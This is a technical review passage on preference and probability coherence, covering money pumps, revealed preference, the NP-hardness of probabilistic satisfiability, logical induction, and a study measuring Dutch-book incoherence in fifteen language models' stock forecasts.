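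Gaps also allow a money pump, but a weaker one. Suppose the agent holds A and has a gap between A and B, and another between B and A minus a dollar. It may swap A for B, then B for A minus a dollar, losing a dollar it could have kept, but its preferences don't require either swap. Gustafsson concedes in *Money-Pump Arguments* that this is a poor way to exploit anyone, because the agent may stop at B and the trader would gain nothing.

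Thornley proposes a policy that avoids the loss, under which the agent never chooses an option that is worse, by its own preferences, than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A then refuses A minus a dollar. Thornley proves that this policy never makes the agent act against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows all the offers in advance, and it can work out what it would choose later. On this view, money pumps give little reason to expect advanced AI systems to have complete preferences or to maximize expected utility.

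Gustafsson's case for completeness also relies on the principle that if a series of choices is irrational, at least one of the choices must be irrational, unless the agent's beliefs or preferences already were. It is irrational to pay for what one could have kept, and neither swap looks irrational by itself, so Gustafsson concludes that the gap in the agent's preferences is irrational. Thornley's policy weakens this argument because it gives the agent a reason to refuse the second swap while keeping the gap.

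The policy doesn't justify cyclic preferences, though, because it assumes that strict preferences are transitive. Suppose a trader makes the hundred-option agent three offers in turn: to pay a fee and keep option 1, to swap 1 for 50, and to swap 1 for 100. If the agent looks ahead, it pays the fee, as in Gustafsson's version of the dean's offers. Under Thornley's policy, it could decline the first two offers and then refuse 100 because it likes 100 less than the 50 it turned down. It would then keep option 1 for free, but it would be acting against its preference for 100 over 1.

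Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, discusses an argument that needs no trades. An agent with cyclic preferences chooses once from the whole set, and whatever it chooses, it prefers something else. Foresight doesn't help, because there are no later offers to foresee. Offered all 100 options, our agent prefers option 100 to option 1, and option 1 to each of the other 98. A gap in an agent's preferences may be defensible, but this agent can't make any choice that its own preferences support.

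### Answers that vary

Language models often give different answers to the same question, so a tester may ask each question many times and record how often the model chooses each option. Let $P_{AB}$ be the probability that the model chooses A over B. By one standard, these probabilities are coherent if they come from a mixture of rankings, as if the model drew a ranking at random before each question and answered from it. The sets of probabilities that such mixtures can produce form the linear ordering polytope, which plays the same role here as the marginal polytope does for probabilities of statements.

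A mixture must satisfy a triangle inequality for every three options:

$$P_{AB}+P_{BC}-P_{AC}\le 1.$$

Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. The first two orderings occur together with probability at least $P_{AB}+P_{BC}-1$, so $P_{AC}$ must be at least that high.

For up to five options, the triangle inequalities are enough, along with the requirements that no probability is negative and that $P_{AB}+P_{BA}=1$. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) relies on this to test Llama models on sets of five gambles, and finds few violations. *A Note on Small Linear-Ordering Polytopes* (Reinelt, 1993) shows that six options need 910 inequalities, of which 840 are neither triangle inequalities nor non-negativity requirements. Two earlier papers, from 1969 and 1972, had assumed that triangle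 inequalities would suffice for any number of options.

An agent's choices can satisfy every triangle inequality and still fit no mixture of rankings. For example, an agent choosing among six options, A, B, C, X, Y and Z, might always prefer Y and Z to A, X and Z to B, and X and Y to C, and toss a coin for every other pair. All the triangle inequalities hold, so any five of the options fit a mixture of rankings, but the full set of six does not.

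All six do not. The agent puts A above X half the time, B above Y half the time and C above Z half the time. No ranking can do two of these at once. If A were above X and B above Y, then A would be above X, X above B, B above Y, and Y above A. The three events exclude one another, yet their probabilities add up to 1.5. This is the three-event example again, this time inside a set of preferences. The inequality that rules it out is the simplest of the "fence inequalities" in *Facets of the linear ordering polytope* by Doignon, Fiorini and Joret (2005):

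$$P_{AX}+P_{BY}+P_{CZ}-(P_{AY}+P_{AZ}+P_{BX}+P_{BZ}+P_{CX}+P_{CY})\le 1.$$

The number of inequalities then grows very quickly. The counts for six or more options are from *Linear ordering polytope*, a page in SMAPO, an online collection at Heidelberg University.

| Options | Inequalities needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 5 | 40 |
| 6 | 910 |
| 7 | 87,472 |
| 8 | 488,875,156 (conjectured to be all) |

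Davis-Stober and colleagues avoid the list by treating each ranking as a path through a network. If each step adds one option to those already ranked, eight options need only $8\times 2^7=1{,}024$ inequalities, though the method also needs extra variables. This makes somewhat larger sets practical, but 100 options would still need $100\times 2^{99}$ inequalities.

A different standard requires only that the agent's majority preferences, meaning the option it chooses more often in each pair, be transitive. Neither standard implies the other. For example, an agent that draws one of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB with equal probability is a mixture of rankings, but it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A each two thirds of the time.

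### Choices from budgets

Economists usually infer preferences from purchases. Suppose an agent has an income of 7 and faces three sets of prices for three goods. It buys bundle K = (2, 1, 0) at the first prices, L = (0, 2, 1) at the second and M = (1, 0, 2) at the third. The table gives the cost of each bundle.

| Prices | Cost of K | Cost of L | Cost of M | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 3) | 7 | 5 | 9 | K |
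| (3, 3, 1) | 9 | 7 | 5 | L |
| (1, 3, 3) | 5 | 9 | 7 | M |

The agent chose K when it could have had L for less, which reveals a preference for K over L. Its other choices similarly reveal a preference for L over M and for M over K. Any two of the choices are consistent. When the agent bought L, K cost 9, which was over its budget, so that choice doesn't reveal a preference for L over K. But the three preferences together form a cycle, so no utility function that values more of each good fits all three choices.

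A trader could profit from this by buying L for 5 at the first prices and selling it to the agent for 7 at the second prices, then doing the same with M and K. The trader makes 2 on each sale, or 6 of the 21 that the agent spends.

Three axioms set different standards of consistency for such data. An agent violates the weak axiom of revealed preference by choosing one bundle when a different one is affordable, and choosing the second when the first is affordable. The strong axiom extends this to chains of any length. The generalized axiom does too, but it allows for indifference, so a chain violates it only if it closes with a bundle that cost strictly less than the agent spent. As Peters and Wakker (1996) recount, Ville and Houthakker showed that the strong axiom is necessary and sufficient for choices to maximize some preference ordering, which left open whether the weak axiom was sufficient.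 The purchases of K, L and M satisfy the weak axiom but violate the other two.

With two goods, the weak axiom is enough to rule out cycles. Hugh Rose proved this in 1958, and *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) notes that the result also holds for the generalized axiom. For a cycle of three, the reason is geometric. One of the three bundles always lies between the other two in its mix of goods. Call it $y$, and label the others $x$ and $z$ so that the agent prefers $x$ to $z$, $z$ to $y$ and $y$ to $x$. Suppose the agent spends its whole income each time.

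If $y$ lies on or below the straight line between $x$ and $z$, the agent could afford $y$ when it chose $x$, because it could afford both $x$ and $z$. It then prefers $x$ to $y$ as well as $y$ to $x$, and checking that pair reveals the inconsistency. If $y$ lies above the line, there are two cases. If the agent could afford $x$ when it chose $z$, then $x$ and $z$ are an inconsistent pair. If it could not afford $x$, it could not afford $y$ either, which contradicts its preference for $z$ over $y$.

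With three goods, three bundles can be arranged so that none lies between the other two, as with K, L and M. David Gale published the first counterexample in 1960, a rule for spending on three goods that satisfies the weak axiom but not the strong one. Peters and Wakker extended it to any larger number of goods in 1994. *On Gale's Contribution in Revealed Preference Theory* (2022) finds that Gale's paper did not fully prove that the rule cannot come from maximizing a preference ordering, and gives three complete proofs.

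The two-good result can extend to more goods if the prices are restricted. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (2024) describes a condition on every three sets of prices, called a triangular configuration, under which the weak and strong axioms coincide for any number of goods. The prices in the table must violate this condition, because the choices made at them satisfy the weak axiom but not the strong one.

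Checking triples of purchases isn't enough in general either, because budgets leave many pairs of goods uncompared. Suppose there are four goods and four days. Each day the agent spends $2 on one unit of that day's good, while the next day's good (the first good, on day four) costs $1 and the other two cost $4 each. The four purchases form a cycle, but no three of them do, because the agent can never afford the first and third goods, or the second and fourth, as alternatives on the same day. The same pattern with 100 goods gives 100 purchases, any 99 of which fit a utility function.

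This limits what economists can conclude from one of the best-known tests of a language model's preferences. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets in tasks about risk, time, sharing and food. They scored the choices with the critical cost efficiency index, which is 1 for consistent choices and falls the more the budgets must be shrunk to remove every violation. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people in comparable experiments, but that each task had only two goods and relatively few budgets.

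Chen and colleagues could detect pairs of inconsistent choices, and by Rose's theorem, if every pair was consistent, their data could not contain a longer cycle. Their experiment therefore could not reveal whether GPT-3.5 has the kind of fault that appears only with three or more goods. The purchases of K, L and M show how large such a fault can be. Any two of them score a perfect 1, but all three together score 5/7, or about 0.71.

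### Penalties that cover every answer given

For budget choices, Andrews's training penalty is 1 minus the critical cost efficiency index. It relies on Afriat's theorem, under which a finite set of budget choices satisfies the generalized axiom if and only if a continuous, increasing and concave utility function fits it. A penalty of zero therefore rules out cycles of every length among those choices, except that the index can equal 1 despite a violation if some bundle costs exactly what the agent spent. Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random from a continuous distribution removes this exception with probability one, provided the agent spends its whole income and the incomes don't depend on the prices.

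The first two penalties cover probabilities and budget choices separately, and a third covers them together. An agent may rank bundles consistently even though no single set of beliefs explains the ranking. Suppose it can buy sun tickets, which pay $1 if it's sunny, and rain tickets, which pay $1 if it rains. With $1.60 to spend, and prices of 20 cents for sun and 40 cents for rain, it buys two sun tickets and three rain tickets. If extra money matters less the more the agent has, this makes sense only if it thinks rain is at least twice as likely as sun. With $35 to spend, and prices of 20 cents for sun and 30 cents for rain, it buys 100 sun tickets and 50 rain tickets, which makes sense only if it thinks rain is at most one and a half times as likely as sun.

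The two purchases satisfy the generalized axiom, because the second was far too expensive for the first budget. But no single probability of rain, combined with one such utility function for money, fits both. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found the exact condition for such a fit in 2015, and a linear program can check it. Andrews turned the condition into a penalty and found no published test of this kind on language models.

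In each case the guarantee covers only the answers the tester collected. Suppose a tester asks the hundred-option agent about every pair except 1 and 100. All 4,949 answers fit the ranking, so any penalty of this kind is correctly zero. The agent's answers become incoherent only when someone also asks about options 1 and 100.

Andrews suggests that a second model could propose new choice problems based on earlier results. For the hundred options, the second model would only have to track which comparisons are missing, and could eventually cover them all. It could never cover every budget, because prices and incomes can vary without end, so the tested model may pass on every budget so far and still fail on the next.

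## Probabilities for two-part statements: a check that is computationally hard

A computer can check all 4,950 preferences of the hundred-option agent in a fraction of a second. Probabilities can be much harder to check when some statements combine others, as in "A or not B". *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) begins with an example from the AI researcher Nils Nilsson. If A has probability 0.8 and B has probability 0.3, can "if A then B" have probability 0.6? Here the conditional means "not A, or B", so it is false only when A is true and B is false.

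There are four worlds. Let $\pi_1$ be the probability that A and B are both true, $\pi_2$ that only A is, $\pi_3$ that only B is, and $\pi_4$ that neither is. The answers fit a probability distribution if these equations have a solution with no negative numbers:

$$\begin{aligned}\pi_1+\pi_2+\pi_3+\pi_4&=1\\ \pi_1+\pi_2&=0.8\\ \pi_1+\pi_3&=0.3\\ \pi_1+\pi_3+\pi_4&=0.6\end{aligned}$$

Subtracting the last equation from the first gives $\pi_2=0.4$. The second then gives $\pi_1=0.4$, and the third gives $\pi_3=-0.1$, which is impossible. The three answers are therefore incoherent together, although any two of them are coherent. A bettor can sell the agent tickets on A and on "if A then B" and buy one on B, which brings in $1.10. The bettor then pays out at most $1 net, which guarantees a profit of at least 10 cents on a total stake of $3.

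The general problem has the same form. A literal is a basic statement or its negation, and a clause joins one or more literals with "or". Probabilistic satisfiability asks whether any distribution over worlds gives each of $m$ clauses its stated probability $p_i$. With $a_{iw}=1$ if clause $i$ is true in world $w$ and 0 otherwise, the linear program is

$$\sum_w a_{iw}\,\pi_w=p_i\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad \sum_w \pi_w=1,\qquad \pi_w\ge 0.$$

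The linear program has one unknown for each world, so $n$ basic statements give it $2^n$ unknowns. Standard methods solve linear programs quickly relative to their size, but this one is exponentially larger than the list of answers it checks.

### Three colours and two literals

A problem is in the class NP if a computer can verify a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time method for solving any one of them would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP.

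Probabilistic satisfiability belongs to NP, even though a distribution over $2^n$ worlds is too long to write down. Georgakopoulos and colleagues use a standard fact about linear programs to show that if any distribution fits an agent's $m$ answers, then so does one that gives positive probability to at most $m+1$ worlds. An agent with 100 coherent answers can therefore prove that they are coherent by listing at most 101 worlds and their probabilities. No comparably short proof of incoherence is known in general. A Dutch book is short enough to write down, but verifying it requires showing that the agent loses money in every world.

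With three literals per clause, the problem is NP-complete. If every clause has probability 1, the question is whether all the clauses can be true together, which is ordinary satisfiability, a well-known NP-complete problem. Ordinary satisfiability is easy with two literals per clause, because "A or B" means that if A is false, B must be true, and a computer can follow such implications from one literal to the next. The clauses conflict only if some statement implies its negation and the negation implies the statement.

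Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that probabilistic satisfiability is NP-complete even with at most two literals per clause. They start from the problem of colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, which is itself NP-complete. For any map, they construct an agent whose answers are coherent exactly when such a colouring exists:

1. For each country there are three statements, "it is red", "it is green" and "it is blue", and the agent gives each of them probability 1/3.
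2. The agent is certain that no country has two colours. It gives probability 1 to "not red, or not green" for each country, and likewise for the other two pairs of colours.
3. The agent is certain that neighbours differ. For each border and each colour, it gives probability 1 to "this country is not red, or that one is not red", and so on.

Suppose some distribution fits these answers. In every world with positive probability, each country has at most one colour. The probabilities of its three colours add up to 1, so it has exactly one colour in every such world, and each of these worlds is a valid colouring of the map. Conversely, if a valid colouring exists, cycling its three colours gives two more. Giving each of the three colourings probability 1/3 fits all the answers.

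Two-literal clauses alone could not express this problem, because they can forbid a country from having two colours but cannot require it to be "red, green or blue", which has three parts. The probabilities of 1/3 replace that three-part clause. Being certain of "not red, or not green" is the same as giving "red and green" probability 0, so these answers are the same kind as those in the three-event example.

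Four countries that all border one another cannot be coloured this way, although any three of them can. The agent gives 42 answers about them. Its answers about any three countries are coherent, but the full set permits a Dutch book. A bettor sells the agent the 12 colour tickets for $4 in total and the 18 tickets about borders for $1 each. If neighbours always differ, each colour can appear only once, so at most three colour tickets pay. Each further colour ticket that pays makes at least one border ticket worthless. The bettor therefore wins at least $1 on a total stake of $30. This map has a simple fault, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always finds such faults on large maps.

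The result also covers conditional probabilities, because being certain that two statements are never both true is the same as giving one of them probability 0 conditional on the other. Checking a list of probabilities and conditional probabilities is therefore NP-complete too, so asking for conditional forecasts doesn't avoid the difficulty.

### The bettor's worst world

The same paper also gives a method for checking coherence that works quickly in some cases. A bettor chooses a set of stakes and looks for the world in which they do worst. This search is a weighted version of maximum satisfiability, in which each clause has a weight and the aim is to find the world whose true clauses have the greatest total weight. If the bettor profits even in the worst world, the stakes are a Dutch book. Otherwise the bettor revises the stakes to take that world into account and tries again. Georgakopoulos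 and colleagues show that the number of rounds needed grows no faster than $m^2\log m$, so anyone who can find the worst world quickly can also check coherence quickly.

Maximum satisfiability is NP-complete even with two literals per clause, but it is easier for some patterns of clauses. The pattern can be drawn as a graph with a dot for each literal and a line between each statement and its negation, and between any two literals that share a clause. If the graph is outerplanar, meaning it can be drawn with every dot on its outer edge and no crossing lines, the check takes time of order $n^6\log n$.

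The method is also fast if the connections between the basic statements form a tree. When the agent gave matching distributions for pairs, a tree guaranteed that they fitted together, but here it only guarantees that a computer can find any incoherence quickly. Nilsson's example has two basic statements and one connection, so it is a tree, yet its answers are incoherent.

For other patterns, practical programs avoid writing out all the worlds. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) describes one technique, column generation. The program starts with a small set of candidate worlds and solves the equations for only those. It then searches for another world that would bring the solution closer to the stated probabilities, and repeats until the probabilities fit or no world helps. The program can finish after examining a tiny fraction of the $2^n$ worlds, although each search is NP-hard in the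 worst case.

### When local consistency is enough

Computer scientists have studied the gap between local and global agreement most thoroughly in constraint satisfaction problems, where the task is to assign values to variables so that every constraint is met. A simple example is colouring the corners of a triangle red or blue so that neighbours differ. This is possible for any two corners but not for all three. The problem has the same structure as the three-event example, with red and blue in place of true and false.

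A problem is $k$-consistent if every assignment to $k-1$ variables that breaks no constraint can be extended to any further variable without breaking one. To enforce this, a computer lists the acceptable assignments to small groups of variables and deletes those it cannot extend. It repeats this because each deletion may leave other assignments with no extension. If no assignments remain, the problem has no solution. On the triangle, enforcing 2-consistency deletes nothing, since a red corner can always have a blue neighbour. Enforcing 3-consistency deletes every assignment, since one red and one blue corner leave no colour for the third.

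A computer can detect a contradiction that spans many items by repeatedly working out what small groups of them imply. Suppose a ring of 25 corners must be coloured with two colours so that neighbours differ. Any three neighbouring corners have a valid colouring. But 3-consistency requires corners 1 and 3 to match, then corners 1 and 4 to differ, and so on around the ring until corners 1 and 25 must match, although they are neighbours. Consistency training that only compares a model's existing answers in groups of three doesn't work out what those answers imply about questions nobody has asked.

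A type of constraint has bounded width if some fixed $k$ is enough for every problem of that type, however many variables it has. Libor Barto and Marcin Kozik, and independently Andrei Bulatov, worked out exactly which types have bounded width. According to *Robustly Solvable Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2015), clauses with two literals do, as do Horn clauses, which have at most one literal without a "not". Linear equations with three variables each do not, and are "in some sense" the only obstacle. The example of four quantities whose sums must leave certain remainders when divided by 3 is a small system of such equations.

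One consequence of the characterization, explained in *Graph Homomorphisms and Universal Algebra* (2026), is that if $k$-consistency solves a problem for some $k$, then so does a simpler procedure called singleton arc-consistency. This procedure tries one value for one variable at a time and follows the implications through pairs of variables. On the triangle, if one corner is red, the other two must both be blue, which is a contradiction. Trying blue for that corner fails in the same way. Pairwise checks are therefore enough for every problem of bounded width, provided that the solver reruns them for each value it tries.

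Second, problems generally need either small groups or very large ones. *Promise Constraint Satisfaction and Width* (2021) notes that if groups of a fixed size are not enough, groups that grow more slowly than the number of variables are not enough either. For linear equations, a tester could double the group size repeatedly and still miss faults in larger systems.

A problem without bounded width isn't necessarily hard, however. No fixed level of local checking can settle every system of linear equations, but a computer can solve these systems quickly by eliminating one variable at a time. Local checks can fully settle whether a set of two-literal clauses can all be true, but the problem becomes NP-complete once the clauses can have probabilities other than 0 and 1. Enforcing $k$-consistency takes polynomial time for any fixed $k$, so no fixed level could settle every such case unless P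 = NP, meaning that every NP problem has a polynomial-time solution.

### Finding a cycle and repairing a ranking

Preference cycles are easy to find but hard to repair. Noga Alon proved in 2006 that when an agent has compared every pair of options, finding the ranking that reverses the fewest of those comparisons is NP-hard. Developers face the same problem when they clean up contradictory preference data before training on it.

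The hundred-option agent shows how repairing one cycle at a time can go wrong. It prefers 1 to 50, 50 to 100, and 100 to 1. Someone who sees only these three comparisons cannot tell which one to reverse. Reversing the preference for 100 over 1 removes all 98 cyclic triples. Reversing the preference for 1 over 50 fixes this triple but creates 48 new ones, because the agent still prefers 1 to each option from 2 to 49, and each of those to 50. The total rises from 98 to 145. A training method that rewards each local repair could therefore make the agent less coherent before making it more coherent.

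Approximate repair is much easier. Ranking the options by how many others each one beats never reverses more than five times as many comparisons as the best ranking. For the hundred options, this method leaves options 1 and 2 tied with 98 wins each, and options 99 and 100 tied with one win each. If both ties break the wrong way, the resulting ranking reverses three comparisons, while the best ranking reverses one.

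With probabilities, detecting incoherence and repairing it are about equally hard. The linear program that calculates the guaranteed profit also gives the nearest coherent set of probabilities, so solving it does both.

### Paying the cost in training

A model's developers might hope to achieve coherence by using enormous amounts of computation once, during training, so that the model can then answer each question quickly. Dragonevskiy suggests a version of this in which a trained model approximates in a single pass what a linear program would calculate, and an exact program checks the results.

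Complexity theory limits this hope. Suppose that for every input length, a polynomial-size network, however long it took to train, could correctly decide whether any list of clause probabilities of that length was coherent. Since this problem is NP-complete, every problem in NP would then have polynomial-size networks. Complexity theorists write this as NP ⊆ P/poly, where P/poly is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, with a separate circuit for each input length.

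Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that this would collapse the polynomial hierarchy. The hierarchy sorts problems by how many times they alternate between "there is" and "for every", as in "is there a move such that, for every reply, there is a winning answer?" A collapse would mean that two alternating layers can express everything that more layers can.

The proof uses the fact that a network able to decide NP problems can also find their solutions, by settling one variable at a time. The question "for every $x$, is there a suitable $y$?" then becomes "is there a network that finds a suitable $y$ for every $x$?" This puts "there is" before "for every", and the same exchange can remove any further layers. Most complexity theorists think the hierarchy doesn't collapse, and therefore that no such networks exist. Letting a model reason in writing before it answers doesn't help if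 the reasoning has polynomial length, because the steps together still form a circuit of polynomial size.

This argument depends on conjectures that remain unproved after a year of rapid progress in complexity theory. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* that most computer scientists believe P does not equal NP, but nobody has published a proof. In November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of this conjecture for algebraic circuits, which only add and multiply. *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones, so the result doesn't show that NP problems need ordinary circuits of more than polynomial size.

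In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that satisfiability with three literals per clause takes time of at least $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c>0$. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as a polynomial times $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, which is eventually smaller than every $2^{cn}$ but still much larger than polynomial. The result has no practical effect on coherence checks, because the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, as Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

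Even if the conjectures are true, the argument rules out only a network that is right about every instance of every size. A network could still be right about nearly all the cases that arise in practice. Hartmann (2017), in *Phase Transitions of the Typical Algorithmic Complexity of the Random Satisfiability Problem*, notes that computers can typically solve random satisfiability problems in polynomial time for some ratios of clauses to variables. For a common family of search methods, the hardest cases lie near the ratio where the clauses go from usually satisfiable to usually unsatisfiable. Small cases are also manageable whatever their structure, since even twenty basic statements give a linear program with about a million unknowns, which ordinary software can solve.

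### Coherence at no cost

The hardness result applies to checking whether a list of probabilities chosen by someone else is coherent. An agent that only has to keep its own answers coherent can do so with little computation. For example, a dogmatic agent picks one world and gives probability 1 to every statement that is true in that world and 0 to every other. Each answer takes time proportional to the length of the statement, and no bettor can make a Dutch book against the agent.

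An agent can be uncertain and still coherent with only a little more computation. Suppose it keeps a list of ten possible worlds and gives each statement a probability equal to the share of those worlds in which the statement is true. A statement true in three of the ten gets 0.3. All of the agent's answers come from one distribution, so they are coherent for compound statements of any length. The model that answers 0.5 to every question is incoherent, because it gives 0.5 to A, to "A and B" and to "A and not B", although the last two probabilities should add up to the first.

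A list of at most $m+1$ worlds can also reproduce any coherent set of $m$ answers, but finding the right worlds is hard. If the agent must be certain of a given set of clauses, every world on its list has to make them all true, and finding even one such world is the satisfiability problem. If the agent must also give some clauses particular probabilities, finding the worlds means solving probabilistic satisfiability.

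Evidence creates the same difficulty. When an agent learns that a statement is true, it should delete the worlds where the statement is false and rescale the weights of the rest. If the agent was certain that the statement was false, it has no worlds left and must search for new ones. Users want a language model's probabilities to reflect its training data and the conversation so far, so the model cannot make itself coherent just by picking a convenient list of worlds.

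### Logical induction

Some agents don't know which worlds are possible. Whether a mathematical conjecture can be false, for instance, depends on proofs that mathematicians may not have found yet. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction, a standard for such agents that doesn't require coherence on any particular day.

The agent sets prices for logical statements each day, while a separate process slowly lists theorems. Traders buy and sell at the agent's prices, each following a strategy computable in polynomial time. On any day, a trader's holdings are valued in every world that the theorems listed so far do not rule out. A trader exploits the agent if its possible losses never exceed a fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The agent is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it.

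If the agent repeated the mistake in the rain example every day, pricing a statement and its negation at 60 cents each, a trader could gain 20 cents a day with no limit on the total. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep making this mistake, but it can do so for a while, because a trader whose gains remain bounded doesn't count as exploiting it.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this standard. Each day, the program takes a longer list of traders with limited budgets and searches for prices at which their combined trades cannot make money. The prices of any logical inductor converge, and their limits form a coherent probability distribution. If a polynomial-time program can generate a sequence of theorems, the inductor eventually prices each new theorem near $1 around the time it is generated, even if the proofs appear much later.

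A logical inductor is guaranteed to be fully coherent only in the limit. There is no general deadline by which a given set of answers will become coherent, and the program is far too slow for practical use. Dragonevskiy's traders may combine only a fixed number of tickets, so a fault that needs more tickets can last forever. A logical inductor's polynomial-time traders can combine more and more tickets as the days pass, so the inductor must eventually remove faults of every size.

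## Fifteen language models tested for Dutch books on stock forecasts

Language models have no guarantee like the one for logical inductors, so researchers have to measure how coherent the models' answers are. In September 2026, Andrews and Sarkar asked fifteen models for probabilities about stock returns and calculated the profit a bettor could guarantee from each model's full set of answers.

### Fourteen questions about one day

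The researchers drew 50 trading dates from August to December 2025 and two stocks for each date, which gave 100 stock-days. A model saw the stock's last 60 daily returns and forecast the next day's return. In most tests, it did not see the stock's name. The researchers measured returns in units of the stock's standard deviation over those 60 days and divided them into four bins: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or more.

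Four bins can form 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain: four single bins, six pairs of bins and four groups of three. Each question went to a separate session, so the model could not see its other answers. This resembles ordinary use, where different people ask related questions at different times. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) points out that language models have no mechanism for keeping their forecasts consistent when users ask about each event separately. Andrews and Sarkar made 365,100 queries across all versions of the experiment.

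In one especially incoherent set of answers, a model gave probability 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The third range combines the first two, but its probability is 0.0334 higher than their sum of 0.7833. A bettor can buy $1 tickets on the two smaller ranges from the model for 78.33 cents and sell it a $1 ticket on the combined range for 81.67 cents. Any payouts cancel, so the bettor is guaranteed a profit of 3.34 cents on a total stake of $3, or 0.01113 per unit of stake.

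Any two of these three answers are coherent, so a pairwise check would find nothing wrong. The two bins are mutually exclusive, and their probabilities add up to less than one. Each bin lies inside the combined range and has a lower probability than that range.

Pairwise checks can miss much larger faults in the same 14 questions. A model that answers 0.5 every time passes every pairwise check, but four mutually exclusive bins cannot each have probability 0.5. A bettor who sells the model tickets on all four receives $2 and pays out $1, a guaranteed profit of $1, or $0.25 per ticket.

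Checking every group of four answers, however, is always enough to detect incoherence within a single day. A coherent forecast assigns the four bins probabilities that add up to one, so it is a point in a tetrahedron. Each stated probability, with a given tolerance, confines that point to a slice of the tetrahedron. By Helly's theorem, if every four of these slices share a point, then all 14 do. The guaranteed profit over the whole set therefore equals the highest guaranteed profit within any group of four.

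### A hundredfold range

The mean guaranteed profit from betting against a model ranged from 0.002067 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. An agent that gave both rain and no rain a probability of 0.502 would allow a bettor about the same guaranteed profit as GPT-OSS-120B, and one that gave both a probability of 0.70 would allow about the same as Mistral Small 3.2.

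GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence is small, but rounding doesn't explain it. The models gave their answers to four decimal places, so rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005. GPT-OSS-120B's profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Random variation also explains little of it, because 95 per cent of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions.

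The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Their mean Brier scores ranged from 0.1966 to 0.2157. This score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence and 32 differed clearly in accuracy. The coherence and accuracy rankings were still similar, with a correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have seen the actual returns during training, which would improve their accuracy scores, but the coherence measure doesn't depend on the outcomes.

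For the same reason, the method works on forecasts that nobody can score yet. When the researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, the mean guaranteed profit from betting against it was between 0.0070 and 0.0080, more than three times the profit for next-day forecasts.

The other thirteen models were GPT-OSS-20B; GPT-5.6 Luna, Sol and Terra; Claude Sonnet 5, Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7; Gemini 3.5 Flash; Llama-4 Maverick; Qwen3-235B-A22B; and DeepSeek V4 Flash. By December 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and Google had released Gemini 4. These successors may or may not be more coherent. Release date is a poor guide to coherence, since GPT-OSS-120B is older than most of the models it beat.

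Andrews and Sarkar ran their further experiments only on GPT-OSS-120B, partly because it had looked especially coherent in early trials. Other models might respond differently.

### Questions that link two stocks or two days

In one of these experiments, the researchers gave the model the histories of two stocks. They asked it the 14 questions about each stock and 16 joint questions, one for each pairing of a bin for stock A with a bin for stock B. Without the joint questions, no logical relation connects the two stocks, so the guaranteed profit over both sets of answers is the higher of the two stocks' separate guaranteed profits. Adding the joint questions raised the mean guaranteed profit by 0.00244, which is more than the model's mean in the basic test. Joint questions about several days also raised the mean guaranteed profit.

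Some of this increase could come from asking more questions, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the events were related. Every set asked about the four bins for stock A and about four joint events. In a "linked" set, the joint events paired one of stock A's bins with each of stock B's four bins, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that stock A bin. In a "dispersed" set, each joint event involved a different bin for stock A, so its probability only had to be no higher than that bin's.

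With two stocks, mean guaranteed profit was 0.00097 higher for the linked sets. A similar comparison across two days gave a difference of 0.0021. Checking that a joint event is no more probable than the bin it belongs to takes two answers, but the extra rule in a linked set involves five answers for two stocks and three for two days. A bettor must spread the stake over all of them, so the guaranteed profit per unit of stake is a fifth of the gap with two stocks and a third of the gap with two days. This may explain part of the difference between the two results.

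### Coffee, optimism and a gut feeling

Irrelevant details could raise GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence about tenfold. The researchers added a short note from the user to each question, and most of the seven notes increased guaranteed profit, including one saying the user had drunk coffee that morning. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism about the stock and from one saying the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70 per cent.

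For example, suppose such a note moves every answer of a coherent model a tenth of the way towards 0.7. The probabilities of an event and its complement then add up to 1.04 instead of 1, which gives a bettor a sure profit of 0.02 per bet. The probabilities of the four bins add up to 1.18, which gives a sure profit of 0.045 per bet, so a pairwise check would find less than half of the incoherence.

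Useful information had mixed effects. Telling the model how often the stock's return had fallen in each bin over the 60 days made its answers more coherent. Asking it to count those frequencies itself and then adjust them using its own judgment made its answers much less coherent. Naming the company raised incoherence slightly, and adding a news headline about it raised incoherence a lot.

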